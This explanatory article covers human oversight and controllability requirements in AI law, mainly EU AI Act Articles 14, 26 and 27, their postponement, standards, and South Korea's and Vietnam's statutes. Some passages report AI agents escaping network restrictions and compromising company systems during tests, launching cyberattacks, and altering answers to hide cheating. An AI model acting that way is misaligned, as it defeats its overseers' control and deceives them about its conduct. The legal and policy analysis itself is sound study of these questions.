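# Human oversight and controllability requirements in national and international AI regulation

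## What do "human oversight" and "controllability" mean in law?

Human oversight means that people supervise a running AI system and can understand, question, override or stop it. An AI system is controllable if people can direct, constrain or halt it. Many laws and international agreements on AI now require one or both. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed example. Related demands appear in data protection law, in rules for developers of the most capable models and in negotiations on autonomous weapons.

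An AI system can have human oversight without controllability, or the reverse. For example, a bank may appoint a supervisor for a credit-scoring system that nobody can halt, or the system may have a stop function that nobody is assigned to use.

### Two aims

Legal texts use the terms "human oversight" and "controllability" for two purposes, often without distinguishing them. One is to protect people from wrong decisions by a machine, such as a refused loan, a rejected asylum claim or a false match in a face-recognition search. These can occur even when the machine is working exactly as its developer intended. The person affected needs somebody with the authority to review the case and change the result.

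The other purpose is to keep the machine itself under control, which may matter even when there is no decision about a person to review. AI agents are systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, reports in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that agents got round network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI between May and July 2026. They compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. A right to have one's case reconsidered doesn't help in such incidents, because someone has to notice what the agents are doing and be able to stop them.

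A stop button does not help an applicant whom a well-functioning system has wrongly refused. The European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on human oversight, nevertheless lists the power to reverse an output alongside the power to interrupt the system. The purposes overlap, since halting a faulty system that makes the same mistake about thousands of people protects each of them, but a rule that serves one purpose well may do little for the other.

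### In the loop and on the loop

Lawyers and engineers usually describe human involvement by a person's place relative to a "loop". With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists apply "human in the loop" both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. They propose distinguishing "in the loop" from "on the loop" by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process yields no effective decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the system produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, change or override them.

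Baum and Laux place the break between levels 5 and 6 of the automation scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. On the scale this is one more increment of machine authority, but it completely changes the person's causal role, because the decision now takes effect if they do nothing. By the same test, a mandatory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes, because the decision cannot proceed without it.

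Supervisors on the loop can also act at different times. One may watch live and intervene before an output takes effect. Another may read the logs once a week, too late for the decisions already made but in time to correct later ones. A supervisor may also set limits in advance and revise them based on how the system behaves, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. In their example, the driver of a car must confirm each lane change (in the loop) and may override the route the car has picked (on the loop). Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to interrupt, but the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

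Baum and Laux conclude from this that a person on the loop, with the preparation and the position to intervene, may protect people better than a person placed in every decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and many readers take that to require a person in the loop. An official who clicks "approve" on every file without reading it would satisfy the bare wording. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, which Baum and Laux read as a demand for the kind of on-the-loop supervision they favour.

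The argument is conceptual, and it is persuasive partly because it compares a badly run gate with a well-run switch. EU data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22, so the gap in practice is narrower than the wording suggests. Unlike Article 14, Article 22 also gives the affected person a right to invoke. Baum and Laux concede, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", that the switch has its own weakness, because the supervisor must stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part. Even so, they seem right that a regulator can infer little from a person's presence in the decision chain about whether that person could have caught an error.

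One well-studied reason people miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers documented it in aviation long before current AI. Article 14 requires providers to enable supervisors to stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, though supervisors are presumably prone to others.

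Oversight also depends on the supervisor having some ability to assess the system independently, which long use can erode. A judge who reads a reoffending score alongside the case file can still form a view without the score. Baum and Laux contrast this with a clinician who has long worked with an intensive-care warning system. Its predictions may have reshaped the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger, and the effect persists even when the clinician overrides an alert.

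*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more broadly, as the work of a whole organisation. It describes a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to trained people to reduce the risks of using a system for a specific task. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. Baum and Laux are among the co-authors, so the two papers are not independent of each other.

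In a hospital, this might involve a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer who tracks performance across many patients and retrains the system when it drifts, and a compliance officer who can order retraining after reports from patients. Gaube and colleagues warn that a poor arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Baum and Laux acknowledge that there is no ground truth for how much risk reduction is "safe enough", which makes a duty of "effective" oversight very hard to enforce.

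### Controllability and loss of control

None of this supervision works unless the machine responds to it. The standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed that side of the problem in a technical specification numbered TS 8200. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability as the property which "allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". A system can achieve it on two conditions:

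1. It can represent its states to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
2. It can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and its state changes as a result.

A delivery robot fails the second condition if it reports its position but does not respond to a halt command. If it halts on command but gives no sign that it has left its route, the operator cannot know when to act, so the robot fails the first condition.

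The specification describes controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. Controllability is a much weaker requirement than oversight, because the "controller" may be an authorised human or "another external agent". A system supervised only by another program would qualify, so legislators who want people in charge have to require that separately.

Under the specification, the cost of control includes both the resources an intervention uses and its effects on the surroundings. The specification defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Cutting power to a machine in the middle of a task may leave it in a worse state than before. Article 14 accordingly refers to a halt "in a safe state".

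The UN panel's definition of loss of control is more useful than ISO/IEC's nearest equivalent. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), applies the term wherever people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. ISO/IEC has a narrower term, the "out of control state", for an unsafe state in which a system cannot listen for or execute feasible instructions. The causes it lists include technical faults such as interrupted communication and limited resources. This description is a poor fit for an agent that receives an instruction and can carry it out but works around it, while the panel's definition fits that case well. Because the panel's definition requires control to be reliable, one successful shutdown does not establish that people could manage the next.

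Experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk, according to the House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house of the British parliament. The UN panel, writing after the OpenAI incident, gave no probability for a severe case.

### Whom the duties bind

Most AI statutes divide duties between the organisation that makes a system and the one that uses it. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer. A company that builds such a tool for its own recruitment is both.

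The provider decides what the supervisor can see and whether a stop function exists, while the deployer chooses the supervisor and sets the workload. Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act gives only providers the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace and has both organisational and technical causes.

Laws impose the heaviest duties for systems they class as "high-risk" ("high-impact" in South Korea) because of what people use them for. In the EU, a system can qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that product safety law already covers and that needs an outside assessment. It can also qualify if it is used in a sensitive field such as education, asylum or criminal proceedings. The European Commission estimated that between 5 and 15% of AI systems on the EU market would qualify (cited in Laux and Ruschemeier).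 The criteria do not include whether a system's design encourages people to trust it too much.

Rules on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, depend on a model's capabilities rather than its use. Legislators usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. The AI Act calls them general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On its face, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before release. This exclusion is a concern for control because the OpenAI agents misbehaved during training and evaluation.

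### How the requirements developed

The older purpose of human oversight is to protect the individual. A French statute of January 1978 prohibited courts from basing a judgement of someone's conduct on an automated profile of that person. It also prohibited public and private bodies from relying on such a profile alone. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 required member states to adopt a similar limit, which Article 22 of the GDPR replaced in 2018. These rules covered decisions about people and did not require anyone to ensure that a machine could be stopped.

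Statements of ethical principle broadened the discussion between 2019 and 2021. In April 2019, a European Commission expert group listed "human agency and oversight" first among its requirements for trustworthy AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, adopted principles a month later, and UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation in November 2021. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world mostly produced such guidelines and recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and South Korea's parliament passed an AI statute that December. In July 2026, the EU revised its Act by adopting the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

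Concern about frontier models developed separately. At a November 2023 summit in Britain, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of unintended problems of control in the most capable systems. In September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the UN panel, told the Security Council that AI agents had launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

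### Kinds of instrument

Binding instruments create legal duties. Non-binding ones state commitments that nobody can enforce in law, though a statute may give them indirect weight. The main kinds are these:

- Statutes, such as the EU AI Act, impose duties on organisations, and public authorities can penalise a breach.
- A data protection right belongs to an individual, who can invoke it against the organisation that made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR is the standard example.
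- Technical standards, such as ISO/IEC TS 8200, are voluntary specifications for engineers and managers. A European *harmonised standard* carries more weight: a company that follows it benefits from a legal presumption that it has met the matching duty in EU law. Delay in preparing these standards was one of the European Union's reasons for amending the AI Act.
- A code of practice sets out how companies can meet a duty. Developers may choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, but the duties in the Act bind them either way.
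- Treaties bind the states that ratify them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024.
- Declarations, such as Bletchley's, record a political commitment and create no legal duty.

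## What must a high-risk AI system allow people to do under EU law?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand them, override their output and stop them. Articles 26 and 27 require deployers to find suitable people to supervise the systems and, in some cases, to first assess how a system could affect people's rights. None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to start most of them in August 2026, but in July it moved the date to 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for the other.

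### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk category, one for regulated products and their safety components and one for sensitive uses, each with its own annex. Annex I lists the product safety laws covered by the first route, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

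The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrowed this route. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that shortens the wait for a lift is therefore outside the category if a malfunction would only inconvenience people. The provider determines the system's intended purpose, so the provider's description of the product strongly influences how the system is classified.

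Under the Omnibus, Article 14 also no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the other products, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act. In those cases it may limit individual requirements, including the one on human oversight.

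Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system falls under Annex III because of the use its provider intends, however simple the technology. The Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software as an employment example.

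Under Article 6(3), a provider can still conclude that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. Software that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. The provider must document its assessment and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the documentation. A system can never be exempt if it profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their likely performance at work.

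### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph requires high-risk systems to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The provider must meet this requirement and cannot do so simply by telling customers to be careful.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, on matters such as data quality and accuracy. This includes risks from misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee. For example, if customers are likely to treat a ranking as a final decision, the provider has to design the system's oversight with that misuse in mind.

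Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in an on-screen warning that a score is unreliable, and specify that a second employee of the deployer should reread every tenth refusal. Paragraph 3 alone would let a provider leave all the measures for the deployer to carry out, but the rest of the article makes that hard because a deployer usually cannot add a stop function to software it did not write.

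Paragraph 4 then lists what the supervisors must be able to do. In the European Commission's text of the article, they must be able to:

1. understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
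5. intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Supervisors must be able to override a single output as well as stop the whole system. A provider that offered only an off switch would not meet this requirement, because a supervisor who doubted one result would have to shut the system down to avoid using it.

Article 14 requires all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so even the ability to stop the system is not absolute. The article also sets no minimum time for a review. A supervisor with ten seconds per case has the formal power to reverse the output, but it is hard to call that oversight effective. The article does not expressly require the provider to measure how many errors supervisors catch. The word "effectively" could be read as requiring such a test, but the Act does not specify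 the test or a pass mark.

The recitals, which help courts interpret the Act but create no duties, go a little further on controllability. A passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that the system cannot override, and for the system to respond to its human operator. Article 14 does not expressly require either. This difference hardly matters for software that only scores loan applications, but it matters more for AI agents that might work around an instruction.

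### Two people must confirm a biometric match

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the only case in which Article 14 itself requires a human in the loop.

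It isn't clear how separate the two checks must be. If the second person sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match, the second check may add little. Under the recitals, automatic logs are sufficient proof that both checks took place, but they would not show whether the two people judged the match independently.

The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A law must provide for this exception. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. Articles 5 and 26 separately bar police from making decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on a remote biometric match, so police still need one human check even where the second is not required.

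### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk who understands the system but needs a manager's permission to depart from its advice lacks the required authority. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

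The Omnibus weakened Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers of any AI system to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. They must now "support the development" of that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. The Omnibus did not amend Article 26, which still sets the stricter requirement that supervisors of high-risk systems be trained.

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. They must describe who could be harmed and in what way, how they will implement human oversight, and what they will do if the harm occurs, and then notify the authorities of the results. They may reuse parts of the separate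 impact assessment already required by data protection law.

The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and deployers will have to use the final version, according to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

### Are deployers really obliged to carry out the measures?

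Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that this division of labour works. They write mainly about AI agents, but part of their criticism applies to any high-risk system. They argue that the Act relies on providers to disclose information, and that disclosure does not solve the problem of responsibility split among many organisations. Applied to oversight, the objection is that the provider must specify measures that the deployer is barely obliged to carry out. Article 14 binds the provider in detail, whereas the deployer's own oversight duty in Article 26(2) is a single sentence about staffing.

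A stricter reading seems better. Article 13 obliges the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to take appropriate measures to use the system according to those instructions. The instructions therefore turn a measure that the provider leaves to the deployer into a legal duty. Article 26(3) protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, but this is a freedom to decide how to implement the provider's measures. On this reading, an employer may choose who rereads the refused applications and on which day, but it may not skip the task. Authorities can fine deployers for breaches of Article 26.

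The rest of the objection concerns what the duty requires. If the provider writes only "a trained person should review the results" in the instructions, the deployer's duty is just as vague. The provider has a commercial reason to avoid requiring demanding checks, which make the product more expensive to use. The deployer must appoint competent people but need not show that they catch mistakes. Article 27 partly fills the gap by requiring public bodies to set out their oversight arrangements in writing and notify an authority, but this requirement does not apply to most private companies.

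The Omnibus may help because it extended the guidelines that the Commission must write under Article 96 to cover deployers' duties in Article 26 as well as the requirements on providers. The guidelines could specify, for example, how much time a supervisor needs, though they would not bind the courts.

### An example: screening CVs

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores CVs, and a retailer uses it to choose 60 of 3,000 applicants to interview. The tool evaluates individuals, which is profiling, so the provider cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3). But the provider can assess its own compliance, because only biometric systems can require an outside assessor among the uses in Annex III. No independent assessor has to examine the tool's oversight features before it goes on sale.

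The hardest design problem concerns the 2,940 applicants the tool does not recommend. A recruiter who sees only the top 60 can remove a weak candidate but cannot notice a strong one ranked 2,000th. The power to override means little unless the recruiter can open any application and move it up, and somebody has time to review a sample of the low scores.

The Act does not prescribe particular features. The arrangements below are one plausible way of meeting each part of Article 14(4).

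| Supervisors must be able to | What the provider builds | What the employer does |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the tool | A plain account of the jobs and languages it was designed for, and an alert when scores shift unexpectedly | Trains recruiters on those limits and checks the results of each hiring round |
| Remain aware of automation bias | An option to hide the score until the recruiter has recorded a first opinion | Tracks how often recruiters disagree with the tool, and asks why if they never do |
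| Interpret the output | A display of the parts of the CV that most affected the score | Requires recruiters to give their own reasons for a shortlist |
| Override a result | Access to every application, including the lowest-ranked, with a control to change its place | Lets recruiters change a ranking without a manager's approval |
| Stop the tool | A pause control that sends no rejections and moves waiting applications to a manual queue | Names the people who may use it and keeps enough staff to read CVs by hand |

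Reaching the safe state in the last row may take more than stopping the tool. If the tool automatically rejects applicants who score below a certain level, stopping it halfway through a batch could leave some people with rejection letters and others with no answer. A good design holds all the letters until a person releases them.

The two companies keep different evidence. The provider needs technical documentation, instructions for use and a declaration that the tool complies with the Act. The documentation must assess which oversight measures are required, and the provider must keep it for ten years after the tool goes on the market. Smaller companies may use a simplified documentation form. The tool must also record events automatically.

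The retailer must keep the logs it controls and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The Act does not explicitly require it to record who supervised the tool, what training they had or how often they changed a result, but without such a record it would struggle to prove that it had complied with Article 26. Six months of logs may also be too little if a rejected applicant later brings a discrimination claim, so a careful employer might keep some logs for longer, within the limits of data protection law.

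If the employer were a city council instead of a retailer, it would have to complete the Article 27 assessment as well.

If the retailer uses a general-purpose chatbot instead of the specialist tool to rank the CVs, it can legally become the provider because it is using the chatbot for a high-risk purpose. It would then have to comply with Article 14 itself. The amended Article 25 requires the chatbot's original provider to help with documentation and technical access, unless that provider has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A retailer that ignored such a clause would have to show effective oversight of a system whose workings it could not inspect.

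### Why the EU postponed the duties

According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the European Parliament adopted its position on the amending regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for Annex III systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which does not match the Official Journal.

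The regulation postponed Articles 14, 26 and 27 by sixteen months for the uses in Annex III and by twelve months for the products in Annex I. Articles 14 and 26 keep their original wording.

Lawmakers said they delayed the rules mainly because standards, official guidance and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were not ready on time. According to Recital 40 of the regulation, keeping the original date would have risked a significant rise in costs. Products get more time than the uses listed in Annex III because the original Act had also given them an extra year.

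### The missing standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards that providers of high-risk systems could follow to be presumed compliant. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. That autumn, their technical board took decisions to support the committee writing the standards, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

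Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the first standard reached the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. It covers quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to stay compliant, and gives no presumption of conformity for the design of human oversight. The draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency. The European Parliament's note listed every standard except the one on quality management as still in development in October 2026.

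Napolitano points out that the Act sets out what companies must achieve, while standards determine how they can achieve it. She is writing about a draft standard on bias, but her point applies at least as strongly to oversight. Article 14 does not specify what "effectively" means, how separate the two biometric checks must be, or when a stop function is disproportionate. If a standard on oversight settles these questions, most companies will probably adopt its answers without questioning them.

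Who writes the standard therefore matters. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, alleged that large technology companies dominated the committee. According to the Ombudsman, the complainant also objected that the committee's minutes were not public and that the European Commission had not required the standards bodies to publish the names of the committee's members and the interests they represented. The Commission replied that recognised standards bodies develop the texts at its request and that a review follows.

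The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the Commission. She accepted that it had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She still pressed it to make the process more open, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026). Her finding covers the Commission's administrative conduct and does not settle whether the committee's membership is balanced.

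Companies that want help sooner can use the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The guideline is devoted to Article 14 and refers to the 2024 version of the Act, but that article has not changed since. Unlike a harmonised standard, it creates no presumption of compliance. The Commission's guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law are due by 1 August 2027, only four months before the rules for Annex III begin to apply.

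### Was the delay justified?

The main argument for waiting is that the text is vague. A provider that builds an interface in 2026 may have to rebuild it once the standard appears. Authorities in 27 countries could also interpret "appropriate and proportionate" differently, and some countries had no authority ready to answer questions. This would be harder for a small company to handle than for a large one with its own lawyers.

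These arguments are good for the provider's duties but much weaker for the deployer's. Standards are voluntary, and an employer does not need one to choose a competent recruiter, train her and let her overrule the software. Although parts of Article 26 depend on instructions that providers need not yet write, the duty to assign suitable people does not, so lawmakers could have let it start on time.

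Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the delay from the opposite direction. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only gained time. Even if the Act's demands are reasonable, the new dates pose a problem because they are fixed, whether or not the oversight standard is ready. After two missed deadlines, it may well not be, and companies could be asking for another postponement in late 2027.

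The delay will also leave some systems exempt after it ends. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. If one unit is sold before then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. If the CV tool goes on sale in November 2027 and its design stays the same, the software company can keep selling it in 2029 without meeting Article 14, and the retailer can use it without meeting Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no such deadline for private employers.

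## Which other countries have written human oversight into AI statutes?

South Korea, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have AI statutes in force that provide for human oversight, and Brazil's Senate has passed a bill that would do the same. South Korea's rules are detailed, but a company can often avoid them by having a person make the final decision. Vietnam makes oversight a principle for every AI system and a duty for high-risk ones. Japan, India and the United Kingdom rely on AI promotion, guidance or existing regulators instead of imposing a general duty of oversight.

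### What counts as high-impact AI in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 2 defines high-impact AI in two parts, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University. The system must have "the potential to significantly impact human life, safety, or fundamental rights", and it must operate in one of these areas:

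- energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities
- health care and medical devices
- transport
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests
- evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and lending
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checks on whether someone qualifies for a service
- assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

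The government can add areas by presidential decree. The news site Bizhankook gives an example of high-impact AI as a self-driving vehicle of Level 4 or above, which does not need a human to intervene.

According to *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by the lawyer Eichen, guidelines from the Ministry of Science and ICT turn the definition into a two-step test. A company first checks whether its system operates in a listed area. If it does, the company assesses how seriously the system could affect life, safety or fundamental rights, using criteria that differ by sector. For decisions about individuals, one criterion is whether the person could recover from the harm. The company must document its assessment before deployment. It can ask the ministry, which enforces the Act, to confirm the result, but the answer does not bind a court.

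### Human review as a way out

Human involvement affects the second step. Eichen explains that a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision. It is more likely to be high-impact if the review is a formality or the decision relies substantively on the output. This doesn't apply in every sector; for medical devices, high-impact status depends on the classes in a separate statute on digital medical products.

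Under the EU's AI Act, software that scores loan applicants stays high-risk even if a loan officer decides every case, because it profiles the applicants. In South Korea, a bank could conclude that the officer's review takes the software out of the high-impact class. The duties to supervise it, inspect it and keep records of its safety would then not apply.

The exemption has some logic, since a system that only advises a careful official is less dangerous than one that decides alone, and the exemption rewards companies for keeping people involved. But the company judges for itself whether its staff review the output properly, and it saves money if it decides that they do. Staff affected by automation bias may sincerely believe they are exercising independent judgement, and the exemption removes the inspections that might show they are not.

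The test is also hard to apply. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won discussed employees who consult an AI score before deciding on a loan or a job applicant (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Somebody then has to establish how much the score influenced the decision, and Kang said the criteria for this should be clearer. One possible measure is how often staff depart from the score, although a low rate could also mean that the score is good.

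### What South Korean companies must provide

Article 34 of the Act lists the duties for high-impact AI. The item on oversight is very short, reading "Human management and supervision of High-impact AI" in the unofficial translation in Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. The other items cover risk management, explanations of results, user protection and documentation. The national AI committee can add duties to the list, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025).

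The Act binds two kinds of business. A developer creates an AI system and provides it to others, while an "AI-using operator" offers customers a product or service that relies on a developer's AI. An analysis written before the decree appeared found that the obligations applied to both, regardless of role (Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*). The decree and guidelines have since divided those obligations between the two.

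Suppose a software company supplies a loan-scoring system to an online lender, and the system counts as high-impact. On Eichen's account of the guidelines, the two companies would share human supervision as follows:

| Task | Software company (developer) | Lender (AI-using operator) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding when people step in | Designs the criteria | Applies them, and keeps the ability to pause, restart or disable the system |
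| Means of intervention | Builds error detection, an emergency stop and diagnostic tools | Gives staff access to the diagnostic tools and the power to override |
| Inspection | Plans regular inspections and names the people responsible | Does the same for its own operation |
| Training | Trains the lender in operation, common errors and responses | Trains end users in what the system can and cannot do |

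Both companies must also appoint oversight staff with technical, legal and ethical expertise who work independently of the development team. The companies must keep their documentation for five years and publish the name and contact details of the person responsible for the system.

If the lender has not materially changed the system, the decree lets it rely on the developer's measures for risk management, explanations and user protection. The lender remains responsible for human supervision and cannot rely on the developer's measures for it. This seems sensible, since a developer that supplies a pause button still cannot make sure that anyone at the lender is watching the system.

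A South Korean operator therefore has a list of specific tasks, while the EU's Article 26 gives deployers no such list. But most of the South Korean detail is in non-binding guidelines, so a company that ignored them could argue that it had satisfied the seven-word duty in some other way.

If the lender built its own scoring system from a general-purpose model, it would also count as a developer under the guidelines and would have to perform both sets of tasks.

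### Gaps in the South Korean scheme

The Act's definitions depend on whether a business "provides" AI. Kang warned, in 김's report, that a lender that develops its own system and uses it only internally might claim to be neither a developer nor an AI-using operator, because it provides loans rather than AI. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them, so they would have no reason to challenge the result. Kang wanted lawmakers to rule out this reading, though she did not say it was correct.

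Organisations that merely use AI output are also outside the Act's duties. The law firm Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) gives the example of a business that makes its own content with an AI video generator. Such a business counts as a "user", not an AI business. This exemption is reasonable for a film studio but would be harder to defend for an employer that bought software to rank job applicants, since only the employer can supervise the hiring decision. EU law gives that employer its own oversight duty.

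Companies are also uncertain about the scope of the rules. By late September 2026, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online queries, 117 of them about whether a system was high-impact, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Only questions about transparency were more common. Sun Ji-won, a law professor quoted in the article, said that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant" impact and that binding legislation should settle the question.

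According to the US International Trade Administration, the ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation" and is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year. Exceptions include cases involving deaths or human rights violations. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a commentary published by the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, accused the government of weakening the statute by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. South Korea's human rights commission wanted changes to the draft decree, and civil society groups backed the commission in the *Korea CSO Joint Statement*. Other critics called the rules a threat to competitiveness. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2025) recorded both complaints.

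The IAPP commentary's criticism of the law's reach is more serious for human oversight than its criticism of the grace period on fines. The grace period is temporary, but the supervision duty will not apply to systems outside the high-impact class unless their use or the rules change.

Members of parliament introduced nine bills to amend the Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would add AI that significantly influences job placement, the allocation of work or personnel management. This would settle one of Kang's questions, about how the law treats personnel decisions other than hiring. In November, the national AI strategy committee decided to prioritise amending the Basic Act and other existing laws over writing new ones (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Defence and security are outside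 the Act, and the committee plans separate legislation for them.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The government's news portal, VGP, has published an English translation for reference, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law addresses human oversight through a principle, a prohibition and a set of duties.

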